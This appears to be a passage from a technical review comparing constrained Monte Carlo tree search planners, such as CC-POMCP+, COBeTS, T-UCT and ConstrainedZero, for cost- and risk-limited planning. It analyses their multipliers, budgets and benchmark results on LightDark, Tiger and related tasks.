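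Stocco and colleagues explain that when a problem tolerates no cost, a high global multiplier is enough to guide the search safely. The update rules support part of this explanation. Cost is never negative, so when the budget is zero, the estimated cost cannot fall below it and λ cannot decrease. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes the same point in a critique of dual methods for continuous problems: the penalty's weight increases with each update, and a policy is feasible only if its cost is exactly zero.

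Local multipliers λ(h) likewise can only rise or stay the same, because every history below the root has a remaining budget of zero or less. Both versions therefore push every part of the tree toward lower cost, and they differ mainly in how fast their multipliers grow.

The two planners leaked in 80% and 90% of runs, so "safely" overstates the result. Their average cost was only 0.001, but the budget was zero, so neither solved the problem as stated. Some leaks may be unavoidable when the operator doesn't know the shape of the reservoir.

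The scale of the costs may also matter. With an overrun of 0.001 and step sizes of 1/n, 10,000 updates raise λ by only about 0.01. Even a λ of 100 would take 0.1 points off a plan with that average leak, while the whole run earns about 3.9. Unless λ starts very high or the search encounters much larger leaks, the penalty does little to steer either version away from small ones. Measuring leaks in smaller units, which gives the same leak a larger cost, would make λ change faster and might reveal a difference that this test couldn't.

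### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Local multipliers made the agent more cautious in two problems, but a designer can also make CC-POMCP more cautious by lowering its budget. To compare the two approaches, one could run the global planner at several tighter budgets, for example 0.3 in Tiger and 0.02 in LightDark, and plot reward against cost and violation rate. If CC-POMCP+ earns more reward than the global planner at the same level of safety, then adapting caution to the history is useful beyond making the agent more cautious. If they earn the same, local multipliers have only added caution that a lower budget could have provided.

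Varying the search time would separate two other explanations. Errors from a changing λ or from old averages should shrink with more simulations, but if no single λ can select a plan, more simulations won't change that. Stocco and colleagues used 6 × 10⁵ search queries in the LightDark comparison, and repeating it with shorter and longer searches would show whether the advantage of local multipliers fades as search time increases.

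The paper describes the Tiger trees as converged, which suggests that more search time wouldn't change the global planner's behaviour there. That behaviour could still be correct, since a converged search should gamble if the budget allows it and gambling raises the expected return.

In Tiger, one could also compare both planners with optimal or nearly optimal policies. Tiger is small enough for an offline solver to compute a nearly optimal CPOMDP policy, as Ho and colleagues did for their own constrained Tiger problem. Their ARCS algorithm could also supply the best policy under recursive constraints. If CC-POMCP+ earned almost as much reward as that policy, its low reward would be due to the stricter constraints. If it earned far less, much of the loss would come from the search.

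LightDark needs a different control because Jamgochian and colleagues had already shown that a minimal-cost backup makes a search with one global multiplier favour +5 at the first step. Running the planner with the minimal-cost backup alone, with local multipliers alone, and with both would show whether local multipliers add anything once exploration no longer inflates the cost estimates. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* identifies that inflation as a general weakness of dual methods. Local multipliers don't remove it, since they depend on the same estimates.

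Stocco and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could run these comparisons, but none seems to have published a test of CC-POMCP+ or CPOMCPOW+ since the paper appeared in May 2024.

### A reach-avoid comparison

The older planners with a global multiplier still serve as baselines. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) tested two of them, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, on reach-avoid problems, in which a robot must reach a goal region and stay out of an unsafe region with high probability.

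Their own controller has three parts. A simple reference controller steers toward the goal as if the robot's estimated position were correct. A function learned in advance makes the robot gather information until it knows where it is. A safety filter then adjusts any command that is too likely to take the robot into the unsafe region. The filter can run more often than the other parts, so the robot can react quickly without planning everything in short steps.

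One test is a variant of LightDark. The robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 with equal probability, the goal region lies within one unit of 0, and positions of 10 or above are unsafe. The robot gets its most accurate readings right at the edge of the unsafe region. Vahs and colleagues ran 100 simulations and tried two planning time steps for the tree searches.

| Controller | Time step | Reached goal | Stayed safe | Did both |
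|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 1 | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| CPOMCPOW | 0.1 | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| CPFT-DPW | 1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| CPFT-DPW | 0.1 | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Reference controller alone | – | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| All three parts | – | 99% | 100% | 99% |

With the shorter time step, both tree searches stayed safe more often but reached the goal less often. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the reported rates and the explanation that follows it both support this reading.) A shorter step lets the robot correct its course sooner. But a search of the same depth then covers only a tenth of the time, so the planner may not search far enough ahead to find that a trip to the light is worthwhile.

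The gap between 56% and 99% is far too large to be sampling error. But it doesn't measure how well the tree searches solve a CPOMDP, because Vahs and colleagues had to give them a different objective. They used the negative distance to the goal as the reward and the distance to the unsafe region as the cost. Read literally, that cost would fall as the robot approached the region, so they presumably used a quantity that rises there. They also kept the settings that Jamgochian and colleagues had chosen for other problems.

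A reward based on distance to the goal discourages the behaviour the task requires, because the robot has to move away from the goal to find out where it is and loses reward at every step of the detour. In the original LightDark problem, each step subtracts only one point wherever the robot is, so the 100 points at the goal easily outweigh the points lost on the detour.

The safety figures have a similar problem. CPOMCPOW limits an expected sum of costs, while the study counts the runs that ever enter the unsafe region. A 31% rate of unsafe runs therefore doesn't show that the planner exceeded its budget. For a closer comparison, the planner would receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 only the first time it enters the unsafe region, with a budget equal to the acceptable probability of failure. Without discounting, the expected cost would then equal the probability of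 entering the unsafe region, which the study measures.

Another reason for doubt is that the reference controller, which does no planning and doesn't deliberately gather information, succeeded in 51% of runs, about as often as the tree searches. An effective search with a suitable objective should have done better.

In a second test, the robot moves in two dimensions and can measure only its distance from an antenna. Both tree searches stayed safe in at least 99% of runs but never reached the goal, while the three-part controller stayed safe and reached the goal in 95%. Vahs and colleagues observed that the tree searches moved the robot closer to the goal in one direction but never determined its position well enough for it to enter safely. A reward for being near the goal can make staying beside it a sensible policy, so this result may reflect the substituted objective as much as the search.

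## Other ways to adapt caution within the search

A search can vary its caution across histories without fitting a multiplier at each one. The most direct way is to reject any action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget.

### Rejecting what the budget can't cover

Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, introduced Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), a planner that makes its final choice this way. COBeTS searches over options, which are ready-made controllers that each run for several steps. In Constrained LightDark, one option heads for the goal, and another moves toward the light and uses the agent's uncertainty about its position to limit the risk of crossing the edge.

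Options make the tree much smaller. With seven actions and four observation branches per action, a twelve-step plan has 28¹², or about 2 × 10¹⁷, paths. If each option lasts four steps, the same plan has three decisions and 28³ = 21,952 paths. Even with 100 options instead of seven, there would be only 64 million.

COBeTS still guides its simulations with one multiplier, which it updates at the root as CC-POMCP does. Each simulation also tracks the remaining budget down the tree, much as in CC-POMCP+, but the planner uses that budget to generate suitable options instead of to set a multiplier. When the search ends, the planner ignores the multiplier and picks the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget.

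This final rule can select plans that no single multiplier can. If the rover's three plans in the cave were options, the rule would choose turning back, which earns 4 at a cost of 1. The rule doesn't randomise, so it would never choose the coin toss between staying outside and driving through, which earns 5.

Jamgochian and colleagues prove that COBeTS meets the budget however early the search stops, provided every option is feasible for the budget it receives. The guarantee depends largely on this condition, because their formal definition of a feasible option includes the cost of everything that follows it. At the first decision, the condition therefore already amounts to the original constraint. They also informally describe a feasible option as one that stays within budget while it is in control, but that isn't enough for the guarantee to hold.

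Suppose the budget is 1 and an option's expected cost is 2 after one reading and 0 after another, equally likely reading. The option fits the budget because its average cost is 1. After the zero-cost reading, the whole budget remains for the next option. After the other reading, the remaining budget would be −1, but the planner raises it to 0. Total expected cost can therefore reach ½·2 + ½·1 = 1.5, if we ignore discounting. To prevent this, the designer has to write controllers that stay within budget after every possible sequence of readings.

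In 100 runs of Constrained LightDark, COBeTS scored 68.6 points at a cost of 0.027, well within the budget of 0.1. CPFT-DPW scored 5.9 and CPOMCPOW scored −9.2, also within budget. The baselines may have underperformed, since Stocco and colleagues later measured about 30 points for CPOMCPOW on this problem. The options also contain much of the solution, because the designer supplies one controller for finding the light safely and another for reaching the goal, which leaves little for the search to find.

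The early-stopping test is more informative. With three options, all feasible from the initial belief, COBeTS stayed within budget even in very short searches, while CPFT-DPW did so only in longer ones.

A designer who can't write safe controllers can try to learn which actions are safe. *C-MCTS* does this before deployment, using a detailed simulator that would be too slow for planning. The simulator generates runs under many values of λ, so the data include behaviour on both sides of the cost limit. A group of neural networks then learns to predict the future cost of each action in each state, and after training the planner no longer needs a multiplier.

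During the search, the planner prunes a new branch if its predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, which is ĉ minus the discounted cost already incurred on the path. Budget left over on one branch can't be used on another. The method assumes that the agent sees the state, and in that setting its pruning rule closely resembles the bound in an RC-POMDP.

Lee and colleagues had found that pruning works badly when cost estimates come from crude rollouts. C-MCTS uses trained networks, which give steadier estimates. If the networks disagree too much about a prediction, C-MCTS ignores it and keeps the branch, so a stricter limit on disagreement makes the agent less safe. On a version of Rocksample, the planner exceeded its budget when it ignored predictions with a standard deviation above 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, it used more predictions, pruned more branches and stayed within budget.

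C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-POMCP on the Rocksample tasks, and its average cost was closer to the budget without exceeding it. The same experiment also tested an ordinary tree search given the optimal multiplier λ* in advance. It too earned more than CC-POMCP, and on most tasks about as much as C-MCTS, but many of its runs went over budget. Much of CC-POMCP's lost reward in these tests therefore came from having to find λ during the search, not from using the same λ everywhere.

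The learned costs depend on how accurate the simulator is. When the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's rock sensor by up to 32.5%, the networks relied too much on the sensor's readings, and the rover went over budget more often than it did with an error of up to 11.7%.

### Storing the whole trade-off

In T-UCT, the planner that Kurečka and colleagues tested against CC-POMCP, each node stores an estimate of the most reward the agent can get at each level of cost. If the agent may randomise, these values form a curve made of straight segments, so each node only has to store the corners.

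The cave with a sensor shows how the planner combines such curves, if we treat the two readings as visible states. In a smooth tunnel, the rover can earn a reward of 10 at no cost, so the curve there is the single point (0, 10), with cost first and reward second. In a rocky tunnel, it can turn back (1, 4), drive on (4, 10), or mix the two. The tunnels are equally likely, so averaging their points gives the curve for entering the cave, with corners at (0.5, 7) and (2, 10).

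With a budget of 1, T-UCT mixes the nearest corners on either side, (0.5, 7) and (2, 10), so that the expected cost is exactly 1. The mix puts a weight of one third on (2, 10) and gives an expected reward of 8, the best possible. The slope between the two corners is (10 − 7)/(2 − 0.5) = 2, which equals the optimal λ, but the planner doesn't have to search for it.

The curves also determine how to divide the budget between observations. The mixture's cost is 0 in the smooth tunnel and 2 in the rocky one, so the rover gets a budget of 2 if it finds rocks. CC-POMCP+ would give it 1 in both tunnels. T-UCT's budgets average to the original budget, so it still solves the original problem rather than the stricter one in which every history must meet its own bound.

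When a simulation ends, T-UCT recalculates the curve at each node from the curves below it, dropping any point that a mixture of other points beats. Trying a bad action once therefore doesn't raise the estimated cost of the good actions, whereas it would if the planner averaged over simulations. Each point also pairs a cost with its own reward, so a curve can't combine the reward of going on with the cost of stopping, as the minimal-cost backup could.

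Estimates are weakest at the edge of the tree. T-UCT initializes each new node with the result of one rollout and the point (0, 0), as if the agent could avoid all further cost by giving up all further reward. This assumption encourages exploration, but it is wrong wherever some cost is unavoidable, and correcting it takes search time.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the cost limit, then for any ε above zero, a long enough search at each decision keeps T-UCT's expected cost within ε of the limit. The theorem does not cover reward. Updating the curves also takes time. With the same time per decision on small mazes, T-UCT ran 324 simulations and CC-POMCP ran 954.

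In the Manhattan traffic task, where CC-POMCP turned down almost every request, T-UCT accepted enough of them to earn a high reward. Its average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the configurations. This figure understates how well T-UCT met the limit, because the average cost of a planner designed to use its whole budget will often slightly exceed that budget through sampling error. Under a statistical test that allowed an excess of 0.05, which is half the cost of one late arrival, T-UCT passed in every configuration.

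The same tests included RAMCP, which searches for reward alone and then solves a linear program over the finished tree to bring cost within the limit. On the large tasks with a limit above zero, RAMCP succeeded in at most half of the configurations, compared with 80% to 100% for T-UCT. Because its search ignores cost, RAMCP may explore few of the safe plans that the linear program needs.

T-UCT is designed for problems where the agent sees the state. Its nodes are already histories, so it might be adaptable to a POMDP. But it needs the probability of each observation to combine the curves, and with continuous observations most branches would have too few visits for a reliable curve.

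### Limiting how often runs fail, and how badly

ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, does handle hidden states, and it limits the probability of failure instead of expected cost. A neural network takes the mean and standard deviation of the belief and estimates the belief's value, the probability of failure from there, and which actions look promising. If an action has an immediate failure probability of p, and p′ is the probability of failing later, the search combines them as p + (1 − p)p′ and averages the results up the tree. A user-chosen factor can give later failures less weight. The search considers only actions whose estimated failure probability is within a threshold.

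At a dangerous belief, every action's failure estimate may exceed the target Δ₀. The planner therefore keeps a separate threshold Δ(b) at each belief node, starting from Δ₀. After each visit, it raises Δ(b) by η(1 − Δ₀) if the action it tried was over the threshold, and otherwise lowers it by ηΔ₀, where η is a step size. It keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest failure estimates at that node, so at least one action always qualifies. When selecting actions, it uses the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀, so the adaptation can only loosen the target.

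With Δ₀ = 0.01, an upward step is 99 times as large as a downward one, so the threshold would tend to settle where about 1% of the search's visits try an action that exceeds it. This 1% is a share of visits and doesn't imply that the agent will fail in 1% of runs. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may deviate from its target when the estimates are approximate.

In their experiments, however, loosening the threshold made the agent much safer. One test was a LightDark problem, where the agent fails if it stops in the wrong place, and another was carbon dioxide storage, where any leak is a failure. The table gives failure rates and average returns over 100 runs.

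| Version | LightDark (target 1%) | Storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Trained with a fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Trained policy without search | 1%, 12.88 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 100%, 6.87 |

A likely explanation is that the search multiplies the score of every disallowed action by zero. If a fixed threshold disallows every action, all the scores are zero, and the search has no guidance at the beliefs where guidance matters most. The adaptive threshold lets the search favor the less dangerous actions again. The trained policy did almost as well without any search, so most of the agent's safety in these tests came from training.

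A limit on failure probability treats every failure alike, however costly it is. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, depends on both the frequency and the size of large costs. At level α = 0.9 it is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Formally, if VaR_α(Z) is the smallest value that the cost Z stays at or below with probability at least α, then

CVaR_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, with u running from α to 1.

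In Constrained LightDark, a plan that crosses the edge for a single step in 10% of runs has a CVaR of about 1. A plan that crosses it in 1% of runs, at a cost of 20 each time, has a CVaR of 2, because one of the worst ten runs costs 20 and the other nine cost nothing.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents a planner for this kind of constraint that also assumes visible states. Every node has its own multiplier and remaining budget, as in CC-POMCP+, but the multiplier rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget.

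Local multipliers have a stronger justification here than in a CPOMDP. Suppose the rover in the cave, with a reward of 4 for turning back, must keep its CVaR (at level 0.9) at or below 1. Turning back always costs 1, so it is allowed. The coin toss has a CVaR of 2, because every run in its worst 10% costs 2, so it is ruled out. Turning back is now the best permitted policy, even if the rover may randomise.

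A single multiplier on CVaR still can't select it, because the costs of the three plans are certain, which leaves their scores unchanged. The dual function gives an upper bound of 5, but the best achievable reward is 4, so the duality gap is 1. Local multipliers can select it, as they can when the limit is on expected cost.

Another problem with applying a tail limit node by node is that the agent can meet the limit after every reading and still exceed it overall. Suppose the limit is a CVaR of 10, measured over the worst 10% of runs, and the agent receives one of two equally likely readings. After the first, it has a 5% chance of a cost of 20, and after the second, a 15% chance of a cost of 10. The CVaR is 10 in both cases. Before the reading, though, the worst 10% of runs consist of 2.5% that cost 20 and 7.5% that cost 10, so the CVaR is 12.5. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because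 the overall expected cost is an average of the expected costs after each reading.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic risk measure, (1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)], which gives more weight to high costs as β increases. The paper states that this is the only risk measure that allows dynamic programming to work backwards step by step. Its tree search provably converges to the lowest achievable value of the measure when the state is visible. The search has no cost budget, so the user has to find a suitable β by trial, as with a hand-set penalty. In a simulated bin-packing task, raising β from 1 to 25 reduced accidents from 40 to 7 in 500 episodes.

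Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee for their CVaR planner. If the estimated CVaR meets the limit and each internal node has enough visits, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For one constraint at level 0.9, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires about 148,000 visits to each node. A planner might reach that count at the root, but not throughout a large tree.

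Their search also treats uncertainty as risk by adding a margin to the estimated CVaR of actions it has seldom tried. A second version of the planner, W-MCTS, adds another margin that shrinks as visits accumulate. T-UCT instead assumes that a new node may be free of further cost. Pessimism helps if the search stops early, but it can also keep the search from learning. The exploration bonus for reward and the margin for risk multiply the same square root, with weights β_R and λβ_C. Once λ exceeds β_R/β_C, the margin outweighs the bonus, and the search avoids actions because it has rarely tried them.

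W-MCTS had the best results in four simulated driving tasks. On the highway, its reward was 0.84 and its CVaR was 0.24, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for an ordinary tree search. It is unclear whether these figures meet the constraint, because the stated limit is 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps of a run. Every planner exceeded the limit if the reported CVaR is per step, but if it is a total, they were all far below it, including the one that ignored cost.

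The tasks also involve little conflict between safety and reward. For every planner on every road, the average reward and average cost sum to between 0.98 and 1.00. An agent that maximised reward alone would therefore also have the lowest cost, so the comparison is a poor test of how well a planner balances the two.

### Learning a multiplier for every state

*Feasible Actor-Critic* and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* use a network to learn a function λ(s) that gives a multiplier for any state, instead of storing multipliers one by one.

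In the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent keeps updating its multipliers as it acts. Its policy takes the current multipliers as an extra input, and at any moment the same multipliers apply in every state. This suits requirements on long-run averages, whereas a function λ(s) can represent one state as more dangerous than another.

A learned function can share experience between similar situations, which the separate multipliers of CC-POMCP+ can't. In Constrained LightDark, moving +1 and then +5 can leave the agent with almost the same belief as moving +5 and then +1. If the search visits each history ten times, each history's multiplier gets about ten updates, while a function of the belief could learn from all twenty visits. The function could also give a multiplier for a belief the agent has never held. It could carry what it learned into later decisions and runs, where a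 tree search would have to start again on any branch it hadn't explored.

To replace λ(h) in a CPOMDP planner, the function would have to take the belief b as input instead of the state, which the agent doesn't see. It would also need the remaining budget d, since an agent with a budget of 0.1 may be able to take a risk that an agent with the same belief and a budget of 0.01 can't. The function would therefore have the form λ(b, d). Dynamic programming in an RC-POMDP relies on the same pair.

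Generalisation can also introduce errors. The right multiplier may be zero at one belief and very large at a nearby one where the agent can no longer meet its limit. A smooth function tends to blur this boundary, making the agent too cautious on one side and not cautious enough on the other. A separate multiplier at each node avoids this, but only if the node has enough visits.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) removed the multiplier in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns a safety value, which estimates the margin its policy will keep from failure, and uses it to cap the value of future reward. Once the cap applies, the agent gains nothing from more reward and has to improve its safety margin instead. They prove that once learning has converged, the policy stays safe at all times from any state in its safe set. In simulated control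 tasks, they observed almost no violations.

The method still involves a form of exchange rate, because the designer has to scale the safety margin to the size of the rewards, and this scaling affects where the cap applies. The method also assumes that the state is visible.

### The methods side by side

For methods that don't search a tree, the second column gives what varies between states.

| Method | What varies across the tree | Constraint | Handles hidden states |
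|---|---|---|---|
| CC-POMCP | Nothing within a search | Expected cost from the start | Yes |
| CC-POMCP+ | Price and remaining budget | Expected cost, with a local budget at each history | Yes |
| COBeTS | Remaining budget and the options it allows | Expected cost | Yes |
| C-MCTS | Remaining budget, used for pruning | Expected cost | No |
| T-UCT | Trade-off curve and remaining budget | Expected cost from the start | No |
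| ConstrainedZero | Failure threshold | Probability of failure | Yes |
| CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS | Price and remaining budget | Average cost of the worst runs | No |
| *Feasible Actor-Critic* | Price, as a learned function | Safety limit at every state | No |
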